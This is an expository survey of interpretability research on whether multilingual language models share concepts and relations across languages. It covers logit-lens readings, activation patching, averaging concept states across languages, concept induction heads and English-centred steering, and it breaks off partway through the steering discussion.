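# Cross-lingual sharing of concepts and relations in multilingual language models

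## What it means for languages to share a concept or a relation

A multilingual language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text in many languages. Given "The capital of France is", it continues with "Paris", and given "La capital de Francia es", it continues with "París". The model may store one fact that it can retrieve and express in either language, or it may store two, learned separately from English and Spanish text. *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues, 2024) treats these as the two ends of a range, with partial sharing in between. The degree of sharing affects whether correcting a fact in English also corrects it in Spanish, and whether speakers of a language with little written material can use what the model learned from English.

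In this literature, a fact consists of a subject (France), a relation (capital-of) and an object (Paris). A concept is a meaning that different languages express with different words. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, write concepts in capitals, so BOOK stands for the meaning that "book", "livre" and "libro" share. The relation operator is whatever the model computes to get from a subject to its object, and it could be a vector, a matrix or a scattered set of components.

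### The parts of a transformer

The models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At every token position, each layer computes a new vector and adds it to the one already there:

vector after layer *j* = vector after layer *j* − 1 + output of layer *j*

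The vector at a position is the sum of the original token's embedding and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream.

Each layer has two parts. Attention heads read from the residual stream at one token and write to it at another, which is how information about France gets to the end of the sentence. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately; researchers call its units neurons. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector at the final token into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Much of the research focuses on the last-token state, the residual-stream vector at the final token of the prompt, because by the end of the last layer that one vector has to contain whatever information the model uses to produce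 "Paris".

### Reading a state and moving a state

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020), translates a vector from the middle of the network into words. It multiplies the vector by the output matrix that the model normally applies only after the last layer, and lists the highest-scoring words. On the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, the early layers often gave nonsense, but by the middle layers the model's final answer was usually among the top candidates. Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, applied the lens to models of 1 billion parameters, each trained on English and one other language. For "The capital of France is:" and its translations, early layers gave unrelated words such as "Human", and "Paris" appeared in later layers.

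A logit-lens reading is partial, as nostalgebraist warned, because a state can contain information that does not resemble any output word. The method also fails on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it gives no plausible predictions for BLOOM, one of the main open multilingual models of its time. Even when the lens clearly shows "Paris" at layer 20, the later layers may not use it.

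Activation patching addresses that last problem by changing the state and observing the effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The experimenter runs the model on a donor prompt and saves its internal states, then runs it on a receiving prompt and replaces one chosen state with the saved one. The model continues its computation from the altered state, and the experimenter records how the output changes.

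Suppose the donor prompt is "La capital de Italia es" and the receiving prompt is "The capital of Portugal is". Without a patch, the receiving prompt yields "Lisbon". If it still yields "Lisbon" with a patch, the patch had no visible effect. "Lisboa" means that the patch carried over the language but not the country, "Rome" the country but not the language, and "Roma" both. The example avoids France because "Paris" is spelled almost the same in the two languages, which would make the outcomes hard to tell apart. Von Rad and colleagues likewise exclude answers with identical spelling from their test of shared neurons.

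A positive patching result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "The Colosseum is in" and its Italian translation. This experiment can locate where the model keeps the language of the prompt, but it does not detect the components that recall the city if both prompts use them, because patching those components makes no difference. A negative result has more than one possible explanation. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, explains an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda describe another possibility, in which the output depends on two components together, so patching either one alone does nothing even though both matter.

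### Four senses of sharing

Researchers use "shared" and "aligned" for several different findings. Von Rad and colleagues, for example, count similar vectors, consistent outputs and knowledge in common parameters as forms of alignment. These findings need separate names because each requires its own test, and a model can pass one test and fail another.

The weakest sense is *same answers*, which can be tested just by asking the model questions. Ifergan and colleagues take the facts that a model gets right in one language and compute the fraction that it also gets right in another. This fraction depends on which language they start from. If a model gets 100 facts right in English, 40 in Hindi and 30 in both (invented numbers), the fraction is 30% from English to Hindi and 75% from Hindi to English. Cross-lingual consistency is slightly broader because it also counts cases where the model gives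 the same wrong answer in both languages.

A model that gives the same answer in two languages may store the fact once or separately for each language. For example, a model trained on English pages containing "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and Finnish pages containing the equivalent sentence could store each version in separate weights. It would answer correctly in both languages, though the internal states behind the two answers might have nothing in common. Ifergan and colleagues found signs of such duplication in models with 7 billion parameters. For some pairs of languages with different scripts, the models often gave the same answers in both, but editing a fact in one language seldom changed the answer in the other.

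*Aligned representations* are internal states that correspond across languages. In the simplest case, a sentence and its translation produce vectors that lie close together. Von Rad and colleagues measure this with a retrieval score called MEXA, which is the fraction of translation pairs in which each sentence's vector is the other's closest match in the other language. A looser form of alignment allows a simple transformation between the two languages' vectors, such as a fixed offset or a rotation.

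A still looser form of sharing is similarity of shape, where the distances among DOG, CAT and HORSE are alike in both languages but the vectors may point anywhere. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) distinguishes shape from what it calls coordinate alignment, and tests for alignment by training a simple classifier to read a hidden variable from one language's vectors and applying it to the other's. In the paper's simplified mathematical setting, two languages that never occur in the same text develop similar shapes, but more data alone does not align their coordinates. The distinction matters most inside a single model. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour, so two separately trained models need not use the same coordinates.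 In a multilingual model, however, the same layers read both languages, so if the English and Spanish vectors for FRANCE differ by a rotation, the later layers need some way of handling each.

Similarity scores also need a baseline. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared small models (125 million parameters), each trained on text in only one language. It used CKA, a score that compares the shape of two sets of vectors and ignores rotation. Across 36 language pairs, CKA averaged 0.78 when sentences were matched with their translations and 0.17 when they were paired at random. The gap is strong evidence that the shapes reflect meaning. The paper does not base its claim on CKA alone, because it notes that a few high-variance components can dominate the score and that the score rises with a model's width and depth.

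Vectors can be well aligned and still be useless to the other language. A toy model with four numbers per state shows how:

| Word | State |
|---|---|
| dog | (10, 0, 1, 0) |
| cat | (0, 10, −1, 0) |
| perro | (10, 0, 0, 1) |
| gato | (0, 10, 0, −1) |

The cosine similarity of "dog" and "perro" is 100/101, or about 0.99, while that of "dog" and "gato" is 0, so a retrieval test would find the right translation every time. But if the later layers choose English words by the third number only and Spanish words by the fourth, a "perro" state placed in an English prompt favours neither "dog" nor "cat", because its third number is 0 rather than 1 or −1. Von Rad and colleagues report a similar dissociation in real models, though it concerns training rather than the use of individual states. When they gave the partner language a larger share of the vocabulary, alignment rose in the lower half of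 the network, but adding English text to the training data helped the partner language no more than before.

*Interchangeable states* meet the stronger demand that a state formed in one language can serve the same function in another. Activation patching tests this. In the example above, the outcome "Rome" shows sharing because the English part of the computation has used a Spanish state for ITALY. Copying the last-token state after the final layer always produces the donor's next word, "Roma", even in a model with no sharing, because the output matrix uses only that state. Patches are informative at lower layers, where the model still has to process the copied state within the receiving prompt.

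States can be interchangeable without shared weights. Zhou and colleagues used sentences and their translations to fit a rotation between an English-only and a German-only model, which had no parameters in common. They then took a state from the English model during a question about a capital city, rotated it and placed it in the German model. They report that the German model's prediction switched to the English model's answer in most cases. (One of their measures is more lenient and counts any rise in that answer's probability as a success.) The same could hold inside one multilingual model if separate English and Spanish neurons both read FRANCE in the same format. Patching a state from one language into the other would then succeed, even though damaging the English neurons would not affect Spanish.

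*Shared parameters* are weights on which both languages depend. Every prompt passes through all the layers of a multilingual model, so in a trivial sense the languages share everything. What counts is whether the particular weights that a fact depends on in English are the ones it depends on in Spanish. Researchers test this by changing or disabling weights through one language and measuring the effect in the other. Ifergan and colleagues do it by editing facts. Von Rad and colleagues disable neurons. For a fact that the model answers correctly in both languages, they find the 100 most influential neurons through a source-language prompt and another 100 through a target-language prompt. They disable each set in turn and measure how far the log-probability of the correct target-language answer falls. To discount neurons that help with factual recall in general, they subtract the fall that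 comes from disabling neurons for a different fact. The measure is the ratio

(fall with source-language neurons − its baseline) / (fall with target-language neurons − its baseline)

If the falls were 1.2 and 2.4 and both baselines were 0.4, the ratio would be 0.8/2.0, or 0.4, so the neurons found through the source language would matter 40% as much as the target language's own. Such tests can understate how much a component normally does. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that become active when others fail, and cite a measurement in which these compensated for about 70% of the loss.

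Using the same weights for a fact in two languages also does not guarantee the same answer in both. The model might retrieve PARIS each time but fail to produce the word for it in one of the languages.

### Subject, relation and word

That last case shows why "the fact" is too coarse a unit. A model that completes "La capital de Francia es" has to represent the subject, apply a relation operator and turn the resulting meaning into a Spanish word. Each of these steps could be common to all languages or specific to one. A model might have a single FRANCE and separate capital-of operators for English and Spanish, or a single operator that works on separate English and Spanish representations of each country.

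The final step must depend partly on language, since the model has to choose between "Germany" and "Alemania", which are different tokens. The first layers must too, since they receive different tokens in each language. The open question is how much of the computation in between is shared. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, studied three multilingual models of 3.7 to 9 billion parameters and concluded that the representations of subject and relation are largely independent of language, while the extraction of the object is language-specific. They examined only facts that the models completed correctly, so their result may not extend to questions a model gets wrong.

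In principle, failures at the three places would produce different errors. A poor Spanish representation of Bhutan should cause errors on questions about its capital, its currency and its official language. A poor Spanish version of capital-of should cause errors on the capitals of many countries, but not on their currencies. A fault in the final step should produce the right city in the wrong language, or a wrong word where the logit lens had shown the right answer a few layers earlier. Real errors will often mix these patterns, but the differences between the patterns explain why a single figure for "sharing" can be misleading.

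### Earlier evidence of alignment

Before 2023 most of the evidence concerned alignment. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained word vectors separately on English and Spanish text, fitted a matrix on 5,000 word pairs to map each English vector close to its Spanish counterpart, and tested it on the next 1,000 words. With news corpora of several billion words, the correct translation came first for 53% of the words and among the first five for 75%. The abstract's figure of almost 90% matches the result reported for the half of the words on which the method was most confident. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) later found that the best matrix varies from one region of the word space to another, so a single linear map is only an approximation. Researchers then turned to multilingual BERT,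 a transformer trained to fill in missing words in Wikipedia text from 104 languages, without being told which sentences were translations of each other. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, trained it to label parts of speech in Urdu and found that it labelled 91% of Hindi words correctly, despite the different script, but the figure was only 49% from English to Japanese. They also found that adding one average English-to-German offset to an English sentence vector led to the correct German sentence more than half the time in all but the bottom layers. Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, confirmed such transfer on five tasks and 39 languages. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, trained probes, which are simple linear readers, to recover a sentence's grammatical tree from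 the model's states. When tested on a language left out of its training, a probe trained on ten others achieved, on average, about 70% of the improvement over baseline achieved by a probe trained on that language, though for Chinese it was closer to a third. *First Align, then Predict* (2021) described the model as a lower part that aligns the languages and an upper part that performs the task regardless of language. Most of this work was correlational. As Dumas and colleagues object, similarity scores and probes reveal structure in the states without establishing that the model uses it. To test whether it does, they patch concepts from one translation prompt into another.

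## Moving a concept between translation prompts

Dumas and colleagues use single-word translation as their task. Each prompt lists five example translations and then a sixth word to translate, so it ends with, for example, `English: "cloud" - Français: "`. The model should continue with "nuage". The prompt stops at an opening quotation mark, so the last-token state is the one at that mark.

The words come from a list of 200 things that one can draw, such as BOOK and LEMON. To find the probability of a concept in a language, the researchers add up the probabilities of the first tokens of all the words that BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, lists for it. For SHOP in French, "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce" all count. They discard any pair of concepts whose words begin with the same token, so that no token can count for both.

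### Language before concept

The first experiment uses Llama 2 7B, which was trained mostly on English text. The donor prompt is a request to translate a German word, such as the word for BOOK, into Italian. The receiving prompt is a request to translate a French word, such as the word for LEMON, into Chinese. The researchers patch the last-token state at each of the 32 layers in turn. They average the results over 200 prompt pairs, which cover 41 donor concepts and 38 receiving concepts.

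| Layer of the patch | Most probable output | What the patch carried over |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | LEMON in Chinese | nothing visible |
| 12–16 | LEMON in Italian ("limone") | the output language |
| 17–31 | BOOK in Italian ("libro") | the output language and the concept |

The middle range is the most informative because "limone" is the right answer to neither prompt, so the model must have taken Italian from the donor state and then retrieved LEMON from the French word earlier in the receiving prompt. At those layers, the last-token state already determines the output language but does not yet contain the concept. The late-range result is less surprising, since patching close to the output produces the donor's answer in any model.

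Up to layer 11, the state seems to contain nothing specific to the translation. Dumas and colleagues tested this with donor prompts that kept the same format but paired random words in random languages, so the examples defined no task. At those layers, the model still answered the receiving prompt with LEMON in Chinese. When the donor prompt had no examples, performance began to fall at layer 4. They conclude that the early state mainly marks where an answer belongs.

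Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B showed a smaller rise for LEMON in Italian, which suggests that these models determine the language and retrieve the concept in overlapping layers. The order of these steps also depends on the task, since Fierro and colleagues found the reverse order for factual questions.

### Independent or entangled

This experiment never produced BOOK in Chinese, the output expected if a concept moves without its language. Dumas and colleagues describe two ways a model could give the results so far.

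Under the *independence* hypothesis, the model turns "Buch", "livre" and "libro" into one representation of BOOK, and has a separate step for expressing concepts in each output language. Under the *entanglement* hypothesis, it has a separate representation for each language, such as German-BOOK and French-BOOK, and needs a separate route for each combination of input and output language. For ten languages, independence would require ten output steps, while entanglement would require ninety routes.

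Both hypotheses allow BOOK in Chinese if the patch goes to a different place. In the next experiment, the researchers therefore patched the last token of the word to be translated, replacing the state for the French word for LEMON with the state for German "Buch". The concept passes from that position to the quotation mark at the end of the prompt over several layers, roughly 16 to 20, so they replaced the state at a chosen layer and at every layer after it. Llama 2 7B gave BOOK in Chinese with high probability whenever the patch began at layer 15 or earlier. When the patch began later, LEMON had already passed to the quotation mark.

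This shows that the model can use a state formed in a German-to-Italian prompt to complete a French-to-Chinese one. It does not yet rule out entanglement, because the model might process the patched state as German-BOOK and translate it from German to Chinese.

The two hypotheses come apart when the experimenter averages over languages. Suppose that the state for a word is the sum of a concept part and a language part:

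state(BOOK, German) = *c*(BOOK) + *l*(German)

The average over *k* input languages is then

*c*(BOOK) + [*l*(language 1) + … + *l*(language *k*)] / *k*

Averaging the states leaves the concept part, *c*, unchanged because it is the same in every state, and mixes only the language parts. If the model gets the concept from *c* and the output language from elsewhere in the prompt, it should translate the average at least as well as a single state. If the states are entangled, they have no common *c*. Dumas and colleagues argue that the average would then be an incoherent mixture, and that the probability of the right word should fall.

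The researchers averaged five donor states for each concept. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean, and the receiving prompt again translated from French to Chinese. The probability of the Chinese word for BOOK was higher than with a single German donor. The researchers compare this to a majority vote, because when the model extracts a concept poorly from the word in one language, it can extract it more clearly from the words in the others.

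The gain from averaging depends on having several languages. When the researchers kept the donor language pair fixed at German to Italian and averaged over five sets of examples, they saw no increase, so the gain does not come simply from smoothing out noise from the five example translations. They found the same improvement from averaging across languages in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, which its developers trained specifically to be multilingual.

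A correct translation requires only one good next token, but a further experiment required the model to write a whole sentence. The receiving prompt is a small dictionary, with entries such as "apple": "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", and the patch replaces the last word to be defined with the averaged state of another concept. The researchers used a separate sentence-embedding model to measure how similar each definition was to those in BabelNet. Definitions written from averaged states in English, Chinese and French were about as good as those the model wrote when given the actual word, or slightly better. It made little difference whether the donor states came from translation prompts or from other definition prompts. Aya 23 8B and Gemma 2 2B gave similar results. The model can therefore use the averaged state for a task other than the one that produced it, which a set of translation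 routes would not explain.

### How far the averaging argument goes

The prediction for entangled states is not certain, because Llama 2 7B's states have 4,096 dimensions, and in a space that large, several vectors can be added without cancelling one another. If German-BOOK, Dutch-BOOK and Spanish-BOOK were separate directions, their average would contain a weaker copy of each, and separate German, Dutch and Spanish routes could all favour the same Chinese word, just as a shared concept would. The averaging result alone does not exclude this explanation, but the receiving prompt makes it less likely, since its examples all run from French to Chinese and give the model no reason to use any other route.

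The choice of languages is another weakness. Chinese is the source language in one of the five donor prompts and also the output language in the receiving prompt. That donor's state may make the Chinese word easier to produce, which could explain part of the increase.

Averaging also shows only that the common part is enough to translate a noun. The states for BOOK could still contain language-specific detail that this task does not require. Dumas and colleagues leave open whether concepts and languages are "entangled in more subtle ways".

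### Attention heads that copy meanings

Moving a whole residual-stream state is a coarse intervention. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) traced the transfer of meaning to particular attention heads. Earlier research had identified induction heads, which repeat text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. Copying one token at a time is of little use for translation, because a word and its equivalent may have different numbers of tokens.

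The researchers searched for heads that copy whole words. They gave the model a string of random tokens twice, with a word such as "waxwing" at the end of each copy. The model splits this word into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took each head's output at the position just before the second "waxwing" and patched it into a run whose first half they had scrambled. If the patch raised the probability of "ax", which is two tokens ahead, the head was probably carrying the word as a unit. They call the heads that raised this probability most "concept induction heads" and the heads that copy only the next token "token induction heads".

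Disabling the top concept heads in Llama 2 7B made it worse at lists of translations, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. When the top token heads were disabled instead, it failed to copy nonsense but could still translate. With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence it was prompted to repeat, changing "in many cases have caught myself" to "I have caught myself many times". Llama 3 8B and OLMo-2 7B behaved similarly, but disabling token heads gave less clear results in Pythia 6.9B.

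To test whether concept heads carry meaning apart from language, the researchers used the translation prompts of Dumas and colleagues. They patched the heads' outputs from the last token of a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, and the model gave the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. If the Spanish word meant "child", the model output the Chinese word for "child". The effect was strongest with the top 80 of the model's 1,024 heads, and Llama 3 8B gave similar results. Patching only the concept heads changed the meaning but kept the receiving prompt's output language, which Dumas and colleagues could not achieve by patching the whole last-token state.

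Patching function vector heads, whose outputs represent the task the examples demonstrate, had the opposite effect. When Feucht and colleagues patched them from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, Llama 2 7B produced the receiving prompt's concept in English. Meaning and output language thus reach the last token largely through different heads. The division is not complete, because in both Llama models the head with the highest concept-copying score also has the highest function-vector score. Answers were also scored generously, counting as correct if they contained the expected word or formed part of it.

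These results make the independence hypothesis more concrete by identifying components where patching transfers a meaning without determining the output language. They don't by themselves decide between independence and entanglement, because each patch comes from a single language pair.

### The same test during training

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the averaging experiment on 26 checkpoints, or copies of the model saved during training, of EuroLLM-1.7B. They considered the possibility that a model starts with separate representations for each language and merges them only gradually. EuroLLM suits the question because its developers have published how much of its training text was in each language. English made up 50% of the text for the first 90% of training and 32.5% after that. French and Spanish had about 6% each, Chinese 3–4%, Russian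 and Polish 2–3%, and Estonian and Finnish about 1%. Swahili, Welsh and Cantonese were absent, although the model translates Cantonese fairly well, probably because it resembles Mandarin.

The study also tightened the method. Its concepts come from Multi-SimLex, a collection of words with human translations, and include abstract and rare nouns such as "afterworld" and "acetylcholine". The researchers formed 256 pairs from 398 concepts, against roughly 100 concepts in the earlier experiments. They let the model write out its answer and checked the whole word, because "organ" and "organizer" can start with the same token. They also compared several kinds of donor. For a receiving prompt from French to English, these were:

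| Condition | Donor prompts |
|---|---|
| Mixed languages | all 42 ordered pairs of Spanish, Chinese, Polish, Russian, Estonian, Finnish and Cantonese, averaged |
| English copying | English to English, so that "curtain" has to yield "curtain" |
| Same pair | French to English |
| No patch | none (the model translates the French word for the donor concept directly) |

The mixed condition always leaves out English and both languages of the receiving prompt, which removes the problem with the Chinese donor for English and Russian answers. Some of the problem remains for Chinese answers because Cantonese shares much of its written vocabulary with Mandarin.

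At every checkpoint, patching in the mixed average gave the right word at least as often as translating without a patch for most language pairs. The unpatched baseline was low at the earliest checkpoints, which often copied the input word instead of translating it, and many outputs from the first two were gibberish. Even so, the shared representations did not lag behind the model's ability to translate.

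English copying tests more directly whether separate representations come first. The model learned to copy English words by the second checkpoint, so English donors should do better early in training if concepts are first represented in single languages. They did lead at first when the answer had to be in English, but the mixed average was close. For Chinese and Russian answers, the mixed average did as well as English copying or better throughout. Körner and colleagues conclude that language-specific representations do not appear much earlier than shared ones.

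The EuroLLM results also count against the version of entanglement in which many separate routes each promote the same word. During the first 90% of training, EuroLLM's parallel text consisted mainly of translations to or from English, so the model had little opportunity to learn a dedicated route from Finnish or Estonian to Chinese. Donor prompts without any English could still induce the right Chinese word during that phase.

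Patching from the same language pair gave accuracy equal to or lower than using no patch, especially for languages with less training text. Patching therefore does not improve accuracy by itself, and some information about the receiving prompt's original word seems to remain after the patch. The result agrees with the fixed-language control in the earlier study.

How well patching worked depended much more on the output language than on the input language. This makes sense if the patch supplies an already extracted concept, so the model doesn't have to interpret the Estonian or Polish word in the receiving prompt. The gain over unpatched translation was largest for English answers, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian, the same order as their shares of the training text. Körner and colleagues suggest that the model's output in languages with less training data is less well connected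 to the shared concept space. For English answers, they also found that the model got most of the frequent words right early, while patching often failed for rare ones. For rare words from French and Spanish, patching did worse than ordinary translation. The degree of sharing therefore varies considerably, from common nouns in English to rare ones in languages with little data.

In the last tenth of training, exact translations became more frequent, while the share of acceptable synonyms stayed about the same. By then, the developers had added text with translations between many languages, whereas earlier text had mostly paired each language with English. This may have improved the alignment between languages, but the developers also raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34.4% at the same point, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

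### What the gains consist of

Native speakers then classified the patched outputs by hand, including all the English and Chinese answers and the Russian answers for 111 concepts. Many wrong answers were close in meaning, such as "drink" for LIQUOR, "dress" for SKIRT or "arrow" for ARCHER. Partly correct answers outnumbered completely wrong ones in every language setting. An averaged state can evidently encode a concept's general meaning before it encodes enough to determine the exact word.

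The manual check also changed the interpretation of the successes. The French word "avocat" means both "attorney" and "avocado". Without a patch, EuroLLM sometimes answered "avocado" where the dataset expected "attorney", and with the patch it answered "attorney". The other donor languages have different words for the lawyer and the fruit, so averaging over them removes an ambiguity that exists only in French. For Spanish "mañana", patching shifted the answer from "morning" to "tomorrow". Other gains involved words spelled the same in two languages. The unpatched model copied French "tour" into English as "tour", and with the patch it gave the expected "tower".

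In these cases the improvement comes from less ambiguous input rather than better translation ability, because a set of words from several languages identifies a meaning more precisely than one French word does. This may also explain part of the increase that Dumas and colleagues observed. Their list of nouns includes LOCK, for example, and the usual German word for it, "Schloss", also means "castle". Averaging over different German-to-Italian examples would not remove that ambiguity, so their control does not rule out this explanation.

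This weakens the idea that averaging improves the representation of a concept, but not the case for a common representation. The average can represent ATTORNEY only if the states from Polish, Russian and Finnish already have something in common that the model can express in English.

Körner and colleagues ran a smaller version of the study, with English answers only, on two larger models. In Apertus 8B, whose training covered 1,811 languages, patching already worked at the first available checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens. OLMo-2 7B was trained on a corpus that was intended to be English but probably contained some text in other languages. Patching worked there too, so some sharing can evidently arise from very little multilingual text. It improved over training, although the mixed average generally did worse than English copying.

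### Beyond single nouns

All the experiments on averaged states use nouns for which a dictionary or translator supplied an equivalent in every language involved. This favours concepts that languages are likely to share. Dumas and colleagues mention the German "Waldeinsamkeit", roughly the feeling of being alone in the woods, as the kind of word they did not test. Verbs, function words and concepts bound to one culture could behave differently.

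Two later studies apply patching to longer text, though without averaging over languages. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) uses phrases whose word order differs between languages. In translations of "the green car", French puts the noun first and Dutch puts the adjective first. The researchers patched the state from a prompt asking for "the red chair" in Dutch into one asking for "the green car" in French. In Llama 3 8B, the next word was "voiture" (French for "car") for patches at early layers. It changed to "verte" (French, "green") at layer 14, to "groene" (Dutch, "green") at layer 17 and to "rode" (Dutch, "red") at layer 19. The word order therefore switched first, then the language, then the concept. On average, this sequence held in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, although the separate effect of word order was small. At its peak, patching raised the probability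 of a word that reflected only the change in word order, such as "verte", by 0.05 to 0.10 in the two 8-billion-parameter models and by 0.02 or less in the smaller mGPT.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, extended this approach to whole sentences. They selected sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, and patched the last-token state from the good run into the bad one. To separate content from language, they compared donor states from the same sentence and from an unrelated one. In Gemma 3 4B, when the donor prompt asked for English, the output switched to English at layers 15 and 16 with either donor. The donor sentence's content began to matter only at layer 17. In directions that shared a target language, the matching donor's advantage on a 100-point translation score rose from 0.4 at layer 16 to 4.4 at layer 17.

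So far this agrees with Dumas and colleagues. But when the donor's target language was, for example, Hindi or Swedish, the switch in output language mostly came at layers 22 to 24, after the concept, and affected fewer than half of the outputs. Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same sequence at different depths. So even in translation, a model does not always determine the output language before the concept. The late switches may be weak because other positions also carry information about the output language, which Qian and Scherrer do not rule out.

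The early switch to English raises the question of which language, if any, the shared representations belong to, and averaging cannot settle it. If a model converted every input word into its English equivalent and translated from there, "Buch" and "libro" would both lead to the state for English "book". The average would preserve that state, and a single step per output language would be enough to express it, so patching would succeed just as it does with a neutral concept. Feucht and colleagues describe the output of their concept heads as independent of language but acknowledge that it is probably biased towards English.

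## Whether the shared space is neutral or English

The claim that a multilingual model "thinks in English" can mean three things. The first is that the model translates its input into English and works from there. The second is that the model has a neutral concept space, where English words happen to lie nearest when a researcher checks which word an internal state resembles. The third is that the languages share a space whose concepts fit English better than other languages because the training text was mostly English.

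The difference matters for distinctions that English does not make. Mandarin and Japanese, for example, each have separate everyday words for an older and a younger brother. If a model converted the Mandarin word for an older brother into the English word "brother", it would lose the relative age and could then produce the wrong word in Japanese. A neutral space would keep the relative age, while a space tilted toward English might keep it less reliably.

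| Claim | Logit lens in the middle layers | Altering a state with a vector built from one language | Distinctions English words do not make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into English | English words | English vectors work best | lost |
| Neutral space, English words nearest | English words | vectors from all languages work equally well | kept |
| Shared space tilted towards English | English words | all work, English ones somewhat better | kept less reliably |

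The logit lens would show English words under any of the three claims, so its readings cannot distinguish between them. This is least intuitive for the neutral case, but a toy example shows how it could happen. Suppose a state has three numbers, one for the concept BOOK, one for English and one for French. The output matrix scores a word by multiplying the state by the word's vector, number by number, and adding the results. The vector for "book" is (1, 0.2, 0) and the vector for "livre" is (0.7, 0, 0.7). A middle-layer state of (1, 0, 0) contains the concept and nothing about any language, yet "book" scores 1 and "livre" scores 0.7. When later layers add French, the state becomes (1, 0, 1), and "livre" scores 1.4 while "book" still scores 1. The lens therefore shows the English word in the middle layers and the French word later, although the state's number for English is zero throughout.

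### English words in the middle layers

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave Llama 2 simple word tasks in languages other than English, such as repeating or translating a word. In the middle layers, the model's states were closer to English output words than to words in the language it was about to produce. Words in that language became closer only near the last layer. The researchers interpreted the middle layers as a concept space that is independent of language but better aligned with English outputs. They did not conclude that the model translates its input into English. The patching experiments of Dumas and colleagues were their follow-up to this work.

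Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, extended the finding to ordinary text and to models with other dominant languages. Their first test, which does not use the lens, measured the cosine similarity between the last-token states of 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations, minus the average similarity of mismatched pairs. Translations were more alike than mismatched sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. This held for Llama 2, Llama 3, Baichuan-2, whose training text was mostly Chinese, and BLOOM, which has no dominant language.

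For the second test, they gave Llama 3 8B the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages and compared the lens probability of the next Chinese token with that of its English translation. In the early layers, neither did better than chance. From layer 17 until layer 31, the English token was more probable. The researchers also estimated an overall language for each state by adding up the lens probabilities of all tokens, weighted by how typical each token is of a language:

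p(language | state) ∝ Σ p(language | token) × p(token | state)

Across 10,000 English and Chinese sentences, the middle layers of the Llama models looked English even when the text was Chinese. In Baichuan-2, English text instead passed through states that looked Chinese. The apparent inner language therefore depends on the training data, not on anything special about English.

BLOOM showed no clear inner language, and its nearest tokens were mostly meaningless symbols. This could be evidence that a shared space needs no dominant language, but it could also be because the logit lens works poorly on BLOOM, as the tuned-lens study had reported. The similarity test is better evidence here because it does not depend on the output matrix.

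Wu and colleagues found similar effects outside language. The state for "5+3" was close to the state for "five plus three", and closer to "two plus six" than to expressions with a different value. As Llama 3 completed such sums, the English number word and the numeral were about equally probable under the lens until around layer 25. The English word appeared alongside the numeral rather than before it, which fits a common space better than a translation step.

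### Steering in English

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) makes the strongest case for an English-centred space. It studied four larger models, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 27B, Mixtral 8x22B and Aya 23 35B, as they wrote open-ended text in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. The dataset has 72 target words, each with ten prompts and ten example sentences per language, which GPT-4o wrote and native speakers corrected.

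The researchers first had each model write 720 sentences and checked, for every word, whether its English equivalent appeared under the logit lens. When Llama wrote in French about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English before the model produced "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but no English equivalent appeared before "du" or "le". In a Dutch sentence, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote "kweken". Mandarin shares no spellings with English that could inflate the count. In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared first for 71% of words in Gemma, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama and 41% in Aya.

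Nouns and verbs often had an English stage, but prepositions and articles rarely did in Llama and Aya. This counts against the simplest version of the translation claim, that models translate whole sentences into English, because function words should then have an English stage too. Part of the difference may come from how the English stage was measured, since a word like the French "du" has no single English equivalent.

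Aya's developers trained it on 23 languages, more than any of the other models, which may explain its low figure. Schut and colleagues also suggest that smaller models rely more on English because they have less room for separate representations. Aya doesn't fit that suggestion, as it has half as many parameters as Llama.

The second experiment changed the models' states. A steering vector is a direction that the experimenter adds to a state to push the output towards a topic:

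new state = old state + *γv*, where for example *v* = state(love) − state(hate)

The number *γ* sets the steering strength. Schut and colleagues built topic vectors from sentences in each language and tested them on prompts in each language, adding a language vector to encourage output in the desired language. They counted a trial as successful if the model's sentence contained the target word and wasn't repetitive or nonsensical. English vectors generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language.

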